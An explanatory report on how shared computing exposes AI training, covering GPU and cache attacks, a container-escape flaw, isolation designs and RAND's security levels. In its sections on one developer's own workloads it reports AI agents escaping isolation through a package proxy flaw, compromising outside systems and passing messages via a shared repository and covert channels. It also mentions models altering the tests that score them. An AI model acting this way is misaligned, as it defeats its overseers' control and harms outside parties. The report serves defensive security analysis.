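# Dedicated training clusters and certification of training environments as answers to the risks of shared computing in AI

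## What is shared when an AI model is trained?

A dedicated training cluster is a group of networked computers that an AI developer sets aside for one training programme. Certification of a training environment is an outside body's decision that the machines, software and procedures used to train a model met a stated requirement. Both have been proposed because the computers that train AI models usually also serve other customers, other projects of the same company, or thousands of AI agents running code at the same time.

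Sharing keeps expensive chips busy, but it also puts other people's programs close to the model, where they may be able to read it, alter it, or pass messages through the surrounding equipment. Where this can happen depends on the equipment, so it helps to go through one training run piece by piece.

### The machines behind one model

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the model's output is good. Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 501.3 billion weights, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection produced them. The first stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. In this case they were graphics processing units (GPUs).

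Accelerators sit in hosts, the computers that make up a cluster. Lablup, a company that makes cluster-management software, documented a cluster of 63 hosts with eight GPUs each in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Sixty hosts trained a language model with 102 billion weights, and the other three were spares. In each training step, every GPU runs some of the text through the model and calculates how the weights should change. The next step begins only after the hosts have exchanged these changes over a fast network and applied the combined result, so one slow host delays all the others. The GPUs held six copies of the model, each spread over ten hosts.

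Lablup's cluster has three physically separate networks, one for this exchange, one for storage and one for management, so that their traffic does not interfere. The storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights together with whatever else the job needs to resume. During pretraining the job saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours. Over 55 days the stored volume rose from about 450 to 963 terabytes, mainly because of checkpoints. Anyone who can read that storage can copy the model without access to the GPUs.

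Developers save the state of a training run often because hardware breaks. Beam's pretraining went through 103 recoveries. Reflection takes faulty hosts out of use and returns them after repair, so a long run can end on a somewhat different set of machines than it started on.

A job scheduler assigns jobs to hosts. For a 60-host job, Lablup's scheduler either assigns all 60 hosts at once or leaves the job in the queue. The hosts also need software, much of which comes from outside. Lablup's hosts ran a packaged set of programs from NVIDIA, the chip maker, and a development build of PyTorch, an open-source library for training models. Clusters fetch such packages from software repositories, which many jobs may share.

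The administrator accounts are shared too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, access (where users and outside data come in) and management. In the management zone, administrators configure hosts, control identities and run the scheduler. From there they can also reach the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on each host's motherboard. It can restart the host, install firmware and change how the machine boots, all independently of the operating system. Someone with that access can alter the host a training program runs on without changing the program's code.

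### Where the model runs its own code

Many newer models go through a further stage called reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. For Beam, this stage used about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. To repair software, for example, the model has to open files, run commands and test the result, so it needs a computer to work on.

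Developers give the model a sandbox, a restricted software environment for untrusted code. In the most common design, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model's code runs in a fresh container for each attempt, and the system destroys the container afterwards. A container starts quickly and takes little memory because it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on that host. A microVM, a small virtual machine, runs its own kernel, so it isolates code better but starts more slowly and takes more memory.

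*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One unit of roughly 160 hosts serves about three million sandboxes a day, with some 380,000 in existence at the peak. A single host has run 3,200 containers, or 800 microVMs. One host can hold this many because a sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model's next command, and about 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. Other developers run comparable services, including the makers of the Kimi models, according to *Sandman* (2026).

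DeepSeek keeps its GPU servers, which it trusts, on a separate network from the sandboxes, and a single gateway carries all traffic between them. Storage is an exception, since the sandbox images sit on the same type of file system that already served DeepSeek's training jobs. At Reflection, sandboxes can request software packages from internal mirrors, and all the sandboxes in a cluster send permitted outgoing traffic through the same service. So two sandboxes that are isolated from each other may still depend on the same mirror, cache and outgoing route.

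Reinforcement learning also puts copies of the weights on machines that don't train them. The servers that generate Beam's attempts pull each new version from the training machines' memory and relay it to one another.

### Who shares with whom

The familiar kind of sharing is between cloud customers, where each customer or project is a tenant. Two tenants may share a single accelerator, take turns on a host, or have their own hosts and share only the network, storage and operator's staff. Public supercomputers work in much the same way. The project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) trained its models on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with many users, where its reservation grew from about 150 to 600 hosts. Midway through the project, an unrelated job needed the entire machine for about two weeks. The cluster also received a new operating system version and GPU driver during the project.

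A developer with a whole cluster to itself still shares it among its own workloads. Beam's cluster served other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days of pretraining. Training jobs, experiments, evaluations and sandboxes may all run under one system of accounts, and both people and AI agents now hold accounts. On DeepSeek's platform, an authorised AI agent can open its own subprojects and pass on part of its quota and permissions, within the limits of the parent project.

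In another form of sharing, parties pool machines that they do not jointly control. *Agora* (2026) documents a run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet in 40 days. Anyone could join, and there was no single site where the hardware could be inspected.

Real arrangements do not always fit one of these descriptions. Upstage trained its model on a single physical cluster, Lablup's, which it operated jointly with four other companies. SK Telecom ran the cloud, VAST Data handled the storage, NVIDIA the hardware, and Lablup the management software.

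### Four risks

One risk is theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the training data may also be valuable or private. Where customers share a cloud, Guo and Tomlinson worry about breakout attacks, in which a program escapes its container or virtual machine and reaches the host. They also point to data left in GPU memory, which the next tenant could read, and to side channels, which leak information through a physical effect such as the time an operation takes. The cloud's operator could also steal the model or data, which is partly why trusted execution environments exist. These are hardware-protected areas whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Inside a developer's own cluster, theft is more likely to happen through an insider or a stolen account. In a pooled run, contributors need at least part of the model to do their share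 of the work, so it is hard to keep the weights secret from them.

Tampering means changing the data, the code or the calculations so that a different model comes out. Pooled machines are the most exposed, because every contributor sends in results that nobody else saw being computed. *Covenant-72B* (2026), which documents a training run among parties who do not trust each other, describes one defence. A validator measures how much a contributor's proposed change to the weights improves the model on the data assigned to that contributor, compared with data assigned to others. If the contributor copied someone else's work, the change should not show any extra improvement on the contributor's own data. *SENTINEL* (2026) addresses a different weak point, the intermediate results passed from one participant's layers of the model to the next participant's.

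To tamper with training in a cloud or a company cluster, an attacker first needs a way in, such as altered firmware, a poisoned dataset or a malicious package in a software repository. Guo and Tomlinson report that such a package affected PyTorch in December 2022. In a sandbox, the model itself may be able to tamper with training. If it can alter the tests that score it, the scores no longer measure what the developer wanted to teach.

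Unauthorised communication is mostly a problem inside one developer's cluster, where many agents that should work alone use the same services. OpenAI's agents turned a shared software repository into an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two programs can also communicate by deliberately using a side channel, which is then called a covert channel. One program varies the timing and the other measures it. Cloud tenants can communicate by a more ordinary route if the operator is careless. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure*, a vendor's guide, warns that giving each tenant its own GPUs is not enough, because GPUs on an undivided interconnect can still communicate.

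False claims about training don't require an intruder, since the developer itself may have something to hide from a regulator, a customer or another government. Researchers who study how to check such claims call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Sharing inside the developer's cluster makes a false claim harder to detect, because an outsider may be able to establish that the machines were busy but not what they were running. Beam's 1.7 days of other use come to as much as 10,400 GPU-days. Nothing suggests that this use was odd, but a verifier with no further evidence would have only Reflection's word for it. On a rented cluster, knowledge is split between the operator, which knows which machines the customer had, and the customer, which knows what it ran on them. In a pooled run, participants can also lie to one another about work they never did,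 which is why the validator in *Covenant-72B* checks for copying.

### Attestation, provenance and certification

Suppose a developer tells a hospital that it trained a model without patient records and on hosts that no other customer could use. Three kinds of evidence might support these claims.

An attestation is a signed statement by hardware or software about what was running or what was done. When a host starts, a chip in it can compute a cryptographic hash of the firmware and the training program. This hash, which engineers call a measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if the files change. The chip signs the hash, and the hospital can compare it with the hash of the program the developer showed them.

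Provenance is the record of the data, code, settings and machines used to produce a model. Here it would trace the model from each dataset, through every checkpoint, to the finished weights. Guo and Tomlinson want data-centre operators to keep such chain-of-custody records. A specification from the European standards body ETSI includes a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of a model's development and training history, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

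Certification comes when an outside body examines the evidence, perhaps visits the site, and decides that the developer met the requirement. (Reflection also uses the word for its in-house stress test of repaired hosts, which is something else.)

The attestation, the provenance record and the certificate do not always agree. The attestation may be genuine even though the training data contains patient records, if the chip measured only the program. The provenance record may list every file and still be wrong, because the developer wrote it. The certificate's value depends on the requirement behind it and the evidence the certifier examined. A certifier who checked only that the hosts had no other customers would not know whether the training data contained patient records.

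Dedicated hardware is meant to reduce the number of parties sharing the machines that train a model. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, analyses an especially clear case, a data centre with one owner and one tenant that is used only to train the most capable models. No other customer's code runs near the weights there, fewer people need accounts, and it should be easy to establish what the machines were doing. A particular cluster may be less isolated, since a developer can reserve the GPUs and still share the storage or the repositories. Certification is meant to give people who have no access to the machines a reason to believe a statement about the training without relying on the developer's word alone. A developer could seek certification for a run on shared hardware, or build a dedicated cluster without proving anything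 about it to outsiders.

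## What harm has shared computing been shown to cause?

Most of the evidence that sharing is dangerous comes from security researchers who attacked machines they had bought or rented themselves. These laboratory demonstrations show that an attack works under the researchers' conditions, which may be easier for the attacker than those in a real data centre. Other evidence comes from disclosed flaws, which are weaknesses reported in products already in use. Real events, in which a program crossed a boundary that someone was relying on, are much rarer, and the best documented one happened inside a single company.

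### Messages between virtual machines

Cloud providers commonly separate customers by giving each a virtual machine, which behaves like a computer of its own. But virtual machines on the same host share a processor and its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When one program fills part of the cache, it pushes out another program's data, and the second program has to wait longer for that data. A covert channel can use this delay.

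Maurice, Weber and colleagues demonstrated a covert channel on Amazon's EC2 cloud in *Hello from the Other Side* (2017). They sent 9 megabytes of image data from one virtual machine to another without errors, at about 45 kilobytes per second. An earlier covert channel on the same cloud reached roughly 0.01 kilobytes per second.

Channels through a shared cache are noisy. Other programs also push data out of the cache, and the host keeps suspending one virtual machine while the other runs, so the receiver misses some bits and reads others that nobody sent. Maurice and colleagues adapted error-handling methods from wireless communication and built a channel that carried 34 kilobytes per second without errors, even while a third virtual machine put a very heavy artificial load on the processor. Some researchers had assumed that noise would make such channels useless in practice. The channel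 failed only when the load started before the sender and receiver had found each other. It was reliable enough to carry an SSH session, the usual way of logging in to a remote machine, which even a tiny error rate would have broken off.

The result is limited because the researchers controlled both ends of the channel. A covert channel only helps someone whose program can already access a secret to pass it on, and doesn't let a stranger read a victim's memory. It is also slow for large amounts of data. A four-kilobyte cryptographic key would get through in a tenth of a second, but the weights of Reflection's Beam model, at two bytes each, would take more than eight months.

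Maurice and colleagues also didn't address how an attacker would get onto the same host as a victim, a problem for which earlier work had found methods. They rented a dedicated host, a physical machine that Amazon reserves for one customer, and started all the virtual machines on it themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how easily an attacker could reach a stranger's machine, but it shows that reserving a whole host for one customer doesn't stop that customer's own virtual machines from communicating.

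The fault lay in how the processor works, so there was no software bug to patch. In slides for a March 2017 talk, team members Schwarz and Weber wrote that their channel had no known countermeasure. The channel did not work between separate processors in the same host, so an operator could have blocked it by keeping the two virtual machines on different processors. That would not have blocked another laboratory channel, which used main memory and worked across processors, although with more errors.

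### Data left behind on a GPU

Guo and Tomlinson's worry that a tenant could read what the previous one left in GPU memory has a documented precedent. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not reliably clear local memory, a small working area where programs keep intermediate results. Another program could therefore read what was still there.

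Trail of Bits, the security company, tested the leak on a chatbot by running a language model with seven billion weights on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card. Each call to the GPU leaked about 5.5 megabytes, or about 181 megabytes for one question to the model. The company could reconstruct the model's answer from this data with high precision. Unlike the Amazon experiment, the attack did not require the victim's cooperation. But SecurityWeek reported that the attacking program had to be on the same machine and listening at the same moment.

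AMD rated the flaw medium in severity. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the remedy as a new operating mode that reduces sharing by preventing processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clearing registers between them. The demonstration exposed a private conversation with a finished model, which is serious for a company that rents out chatbots. It did not recover a model's weights, and the machine was not a training cluster.

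### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Reading the same row of cells repeatedly and rapidly can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip their bits. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have used it against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it working on a discrete graphics card.

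The researchers attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, with its error correction switched off. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they targeted. Even one flip can be enough to damage a model, because a computer stores a weight roughly like a number in scientific notation, with one part for the digits and another, the exponent, for the scale. In the 16-bit format they attacked, flipping the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 makes a typical weight 65,536 times larger, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

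Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five well-known image-recognition models. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit, and either one alone cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit bits that store the number's digits and made almost no difference. An attack on one model took about half an hour. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips hit the highest exponent bit.

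For the laboratory attack to work, the attacker and the victim had to take turns on one GPU, with their data in the same section of its memory, and the attacker had to steer the victim's data onto a weak cell. Two existing ways of dividing up NVIDIA hardware prevent this. One gives each customer a separate portion of the GPU's memory, and the other, NVIDIA's confidential computing, assigns at least one entire GPU to a single protected virtual machine. The attack produced no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory called HBM. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether HBM is more resistant to flips or its built-in error correction was hiding them.

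To counter the attack, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stores a few extra check bits with the data and uses them to repair any single flipped bit. On the A6000, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory.

This advice held for about a year. Three further attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, aimed to take over the host rather than damage models. They flipped bits in the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. ECC still stopped all three, but it did not stop the next attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, and the best of the later three had produced 758. GPUThor produced about 114,000 on the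 same model of card, and about 378,000 on an A5000.

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same small block of data. ECC on these cards can repair one flip in a block and detect two, but it can mistake three flips for one and make a repair that leaves the data wrong. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed.

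Every detected error stopped all the programs on the card until somebody reset it. The researchers could cause about one error an hour. If each recovery took 18 minutes, a cloud host would lose about five and a half hours a day. Repeated errors also use up the card's spare memory rows, and within 18 hours the A6000 had failed often enough to count as defective under NVIDIA's returns policy.

The worst result was full control of the host. After about four days of preparation, a program with no special privileges needed less than two minutes to gain read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, and from there it could take over the host. The missed error was enough for this even when the host used an IOMMU, a common hardware safeguard, to limit which parts of its memory the GPU could reach.

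In that experiment the attacker had the GPU to itself. Reserving a GPU for one customer would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the hostile program could have been one of the customer's own.

Press coverage made the result sound somewhat broader than it was. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes a takeover with ECC enabled on four workstation cards. Lin and colleagues tested the takeover with ECC on only one, the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. That restriction is also worrying, because other customers renting those cards could not have followed NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC either.

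The researchers told NVIDIA and three large cloud companies about the attack in April 2026. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, passed the guidance on to its members and noted that the attack had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a security flaw. Most of the remedies Lin and colleagues propose, such as stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often each row is read, would need new hardware. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

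None of these attacks has worked on HBM, the memory used in the largest training clusters. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards that Lin and colleagues tried, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, so other programs keep running. The researchers expect later work to extend their methods to newer GPUs, and they note that triple flips would still get past ECC of the same strength. For now, the evidence applies most directly to workstation cards and the clouds that rent them out.

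### From a container to the whole host

A more ordinary software bug may have been the most direct threat to stored weights. Containers on NVIDIA hardware usually reach the GPU through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many AI cloud services use. *NVIDIAScape*, a July 2025 report by the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, disclosed that a malicious container could use a flaw in this toolkit to escape its isolation and gain full control of the host.

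Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) scores the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw at 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. By that scoring, an attacker needed only low privileges and did not rely on another user making a mistake. The working exploit was three lines long, and SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* lists proprietary AI models among the data at risk where customers share machines. NVIDIA warned of both data tampering and disclosure in an advisory that The Hacker News (2025) quotes.

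An intruder with full control of the host can generally read the files and memory of every other container on it. The intruder doesn't need a helper beside the victim and isn't bound by the 45-kilobyte speed limit. If one customer's container held a model's weights, another customer could have copied them as fast as the network allowed.

This flaw was also the easiest of the problems to fix. According to Positive Technologies, it affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and was fixed in version 1.17.8. The fix for a related package, the GPU Operator, came in version 25.3.1. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the public record of the flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 18 July 2025. CISA listed the potential technical impact as "total" and the known exploitation as "none".

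A customer with its own host would not have shared it with another customer's containers. It would still have had to install the update if it ran untrusted code on its GPU hosts, including code written by a model. DeepSeek puts sandboxes and GPU servers on separate networks, which makes this kind of accident less likely.

### Between one developer's own workloads

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that during its security evaluations in July 2026, AI agents that were meant to be isolated misused shared infrastructure and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

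In the best documented case of harm, the agents belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own research environment. No rival tenant or outside intruder was involved, so keeping other customers out would have made no difference. The case doesn't fit much of the argument for dedicated hardware, which assumes that the danger comes from strangers on the same machines.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that agents in separate virtual machines could communicate through shared hardware in tests OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. OpenAI had asked the agents to try, and in most of the tests it also pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit.

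The agents had other advantages that an ordinary workload would lack. OpenAI gave them its infrastructure's source code and documents describing possible weaknesses. The tests took place on purpose-built copies of its systems, and the company used the results to strengthen its defences. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors.

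Such tests measure what well-informed agents can do when told to look for a way through, but not how often agents would try without being told. The July incident is better evidence of that, since nobody had asked those agents to communicate. Together, the tests and the incident make it hard to treat isolation between virtual machines as complete, even when every machine belongs to the same developer.

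### Thefts and sabotage that nobody has reported

None of these researchers or companies reports a confirmed case of one tenant stealing the weights of another's frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The toolkit flaw could have allowed such a theft, but CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw. LeftoverLocals exposed a chatbot's answers, and the Amazon channel carried images the researchers had chosen themselves.

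The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. Messages sent through a processor's cache don't cross the network, where most monitoring takes place. A company that discovered a theft might also prefer not to announce it. CISA made its assessment in the same month that Wiz published its findings, so we can learn little from it about hosts that stayed unpatched for longer.

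The research covered here also has not demonstrated sabotage of a large model's training run on a GPU cluster. The GPUHammer attack damaged finished models while they were classifying images. If a weight jumped from 0.01 to 655 during training, it would probably disrupt the run visibly, and the developer could go back to the last checkpoint. A small change chosen to alter one behaviour would be much harder to spot. Earlier research that *GPUHammer* cites used bit flips to plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger later, but those experiments attacked models in ordinary computer memory.

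It is hard to estimate from this evidence how likely an attack is. In the demonstrations, researchers measured exact speeds and error counts, but only on machines they had set up, and one incident at one company is not enough to calculate a rate. A developer deciding whether to pay for separate hardware has to consider mostly how much it would lose in a theft and which of these weaknesses an update would fix anyway.

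## What does a dedicated training cluster separate?

A cloud company may sell a "dedicated cluster" in which only the hosts are reserved for one customer. A defence ministry might use the same term for a guarded building with no network cable to the outside. In between, a developer can give a training programme its own network, storage, administrators and source of software.

### Reserved hosts

When an operator reserves hosts for one training programme, no other customer's code runs on their processors or GPUs. Other customers therefore cannot read leftover GPU memory, flip bits next to the model's weights or break out of a neighbouring container. For this protection to hold on rented machines, the operator also has to clear the disks and memory between customers. It should check the firmware too, because firmware altered by one tenant keeps running when the next tenant moves in.

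The programme's own workloads still share the reserved hosts, and neither the covert channel on Amazon's cloud nor the GPUThor takeover needed a second customer. If those hosts also run sandboxes, code written by the model can pose the same kind of risk as another customer's code. A developer can avoid this by running training and sandboxes on separate machines, as DeepSeek does.

### A separate network and storage

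If the storage that holds the checkpoints also serves other customers or projects, one mistake in its permissions can expose the whole model. A programme with its own storage avoids that particular risk.

An operator can divide a network by configuring shared switches to keep two groups of traffic apart. This is cheap and easy to change, but a wrong setting can let the traffic mix. Separate switches and cables are more reliable. Lablup's three networks are physically separate in this way, but they all serve the same cluster, so an intruder who controlled one of its hosts could presumably reach more than one network.

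Even a separate network needs a connection to the rest of the company so that researchers can submit jobs and data can come in. This connection usually runs through a gateway, like the one between DeepSeek's GPU servers and its sandboxes. A gateway lets the operator inspect and block traffic in one place, but that also makes it a target for attackers. Small supporting services are easier to overlook. A cluster may need services to look up addresses, confirm passwords and send out logs, and each may have its own connection to the outside.

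### Separate administration and software

An administrator can copy the weights or alter a host without breaking through any of these barriers. If the cluster uses the same login system as the developer's offices, anyone who steals the right password from an office laptop can restart hosts, change their firmware or open the storage. To prevent this, the developer can give the cluster its own accounts, scheduler and management network. It can also cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that people hold even when they don't need them.

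Software is harder to separate, because the cluster needs packages that outsiders write. In OpenAI's July incident, the models first exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, which OpenAI had deliberately let the sandboxed agents use. They then got into OpenAI's wider environment, and from there onto the internet. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI's disclosures did not point to the design of the sandboxes as the cause.

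A package proxy typically fetches software from the internet when a job requests it, so it must be connected to both the cluster and the internet. A mirror is safer because the operator fills it in advance and then disconnects it from the internet. But if the operator copies a malicious package, the mirror passes it on to every job that requests it. The operator could wait a few weeks before copying new releases, since someone may spot the malicious ones in that time, but this would also delay urgent fixes unless the operator made exceptions for them. Agents in the cluster can still leave each other messages on the mirror if they can write to it.

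### A separate facility

The most complete separation puts the cluster in its own building, with its own guards and staff. The building has either no link to outside networks (an air gap) or only one-way links. A one-way link uses a data diode, such as an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Because no hardware can carry a signal back, a software bug or a wrong setting can't reverse the direction.

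A diode's protection depends on which way it points. An inward diode lets the developer send in data and code, but nobody can use it to take the weights out. The sender gets no confirmation that anything arrived, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting data. An outward diode lets the cluster report its progress without letting anyone send in commands, but a program inside could use it to send out the weights. With one diode in each direction, the facility has two-way communication again, although the operator can restrict each path separately.

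None of this stops a staff member from carrying a drive out of the building, and hardware can be altered before it arrives. Poisoned data passes through an inward data diode as easily as good data. The finished model also has to leave the building if people elsewhere are to use it.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each arrangement does about the four risks. Each row applies to a developer that has also adopted the measures in the rows above it.

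| Separated | Theft | Tampering | Unauthorised communication | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Removes theft by another tenant on the host; leaves theft from storage or by staff | Removes attacks by another tenant on the host; leaves bad data, packages and firmware | Removes channels to other tenants through the host; leaves those between the programme's own agents | Leaves |
| Network and storage | Reduces: other tenants can't reach the checkpoints | Reduces: other tenants can't alter stored data | Reduces: fewer routes lead out of the cluster | Leaves |
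| Administration and repositories | Reduces: a stolen office account doesn't open the cluster; leaves theft by its own administrators | Reduces: fewer people can alter the hosts; leaves malicious packages that the operator copies in | Reduces: agents can't use other projects' repositories; leaves services inside the cluster | Leaves |
| Facility | Removes theft over the network if no link leads out; leaves theft by people on site | Reduces: nobody can log in from outside; leaves altered hardware, data and code | Removes contact with the outside if no link leads out; leaves contact between agents inside | Reduces: an inspector can count the machines; leaves doubt about what they ran |

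Separation helps least against false claims by the developer. A developer that wants to mislead a regulator still controls the cluster and everything that comes out of it, and the cluster's physical security keeps out inspectors as well as thieves. However, a separate building makes the machines easier to count.

### How much can leave through a narrow link

An outgoing link may be acceptable if it is slow enough. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. The time needed to send it is its size divided by the speed of the link. The table compares this time with the times for two much smaller items, a piece of code 1,000 characters long (8,000 bits) and a 256-bit cryptographic key.

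| Outgoing speed | Whole model | Piece of code | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 8 microseconds | 0.26 microseconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 8 milliseconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | 507 years | 8 seconds | a quarter of a second |

An intruder could steal the model overnight over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the theft would take half a year of steady traffic, during which someone might notice it and the model would probably lose some of its value. At one kilobit per second, it would take about 500 years, which is too long to be worth trying.

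A patient attacker can cut these times to a quarter by rounding each weight to 4 bits, though this somewhat lowers the model's quality. The attacker can also send data over many channels at once, since a thousand one-kilobit channels together carry a megabit. Even so, a limit on outgoing traffic can make stealing the weights over the network very slow.

The same limit does almost nothing to protect small secrets. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) described algorithmic secrets as much harder to secure than weights because they can be just a couple of lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the US research institute RAND, covers this kind of knowledge, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Its main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few places hold a complete insight and only people who need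 it can see it. RAND thinks protection against highly capable states could also require isolated facilities.

A stolen key can be worse than a stolen piece of code, because it may let the attacker log in by a faster route and fetch the weights. Agents also need very little capacity to coordinate, since a short hint about how a test works fits into a few hundred bits. Slow channels therefore matter much more for secrets and coordination than for stealing weights. An operator worried about coordination has to close these channels or detect their use, because slowing them down won't be enough.

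In reinforcement learning, the limit also has to go around both the training hosts and the servers that generate the model's attempts. Those servers repeatedly receive new copies of the weights, as at Reflection, so they need fast links to the training hosts.

### RAND's security levels

How much separation a developer needs depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, proposed five security levels, now called SL1 to SL5. It focuses on weights because they embody the developer's investment in data, algorithms and computing, and because a thief who has them can misuse the model almost without restraint.

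The levels describe which attackers a developer can withstand. In Thiergart's summary, an organisation at SL1 can defend against amateurs, and one at SL3 can cope with cybercrime syndicates or insiders. SL5 is for an organisation that a state's hackers treat as a priority target. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says the report recommends SL4 and SL5 for models with dangerous capabilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines SL5, the top level, as protection that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers.

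A security level is therefore different from a degree of separation. Reserving hosts doesn't bring a developer to any particular level, and a cluster in its own building could still be easy to steal from if its administrators are careless. Separation matters more at higher security levels, where Thiergart mentions air-gapping as one possible step.

Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for US developers, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps taking some SL4 measures and others well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. Both estimates are informed guesses because, as Thiergart pointed out, such ratings are not public.

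### RAND's design for a sealed data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) contains a design for an SL5 facility for inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. The facility has to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data against the most advanced state attackers.

RAND starts by partitioning the system, so that an intruder in one part does not automatically control the others. It uses data diodes to make some links one-way. It calls for formal verification of the rules for moving data between partitions, which means a mathematical proof that the design does what its specification requires. The proof covers only what is in the specification, so if the specification omits timing, for example, the proof doesn't rule out a leak through timing.

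RAND also wants the equipment to have as few features as possible, from the overall concept down to the circuits, because attackers can't exploit a feature that isn't there and nobody has to verify it.

RAND's proposed facility has little connectivity, runs fixed software and admits few people. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it won't suit most other uses. Its claim that such facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies" refers to the component technologies. The facility itself is still a proposal with no operating record, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

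In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. A little over a year later, RAND answered that it could, for a narrow set of uses.

### Why training is harder to enclose

Fixed software is tolerable for a finished model, whose weights no longer change. But a training team changes its code often, sometimes daily, and every change to a formally verified component would need a new proof. The machines also change, as they did during the Apertus and Beam runs, and repeatedly sending faulty hosts out for repair is awkward when few people may enter the building.

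Pretraining data is easier to supply, because the developer can collect most of the text beforehand and send it in through an inward diode. During reinforcement learning, the model installs packages, runs programs and searches the web from its sandboxes, so the enclosure has to contain everything the model might request or have a link to it.

An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI similarly explained in September 2026 that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test training environments, as reported in InfoCom's Greek news article *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Nearly every post the engineer wrote drew five to ten comments suggesting that OpenAI simply disconnect its models. The engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier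 AI Models From Live Internet*.

Moving researchers inside may be the hardest part of isolating a training cluster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean stationing research teams on site, in Iowa or wherever the centres are. He doubted that this would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert, and that dividing up knowledge as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow the work too much.

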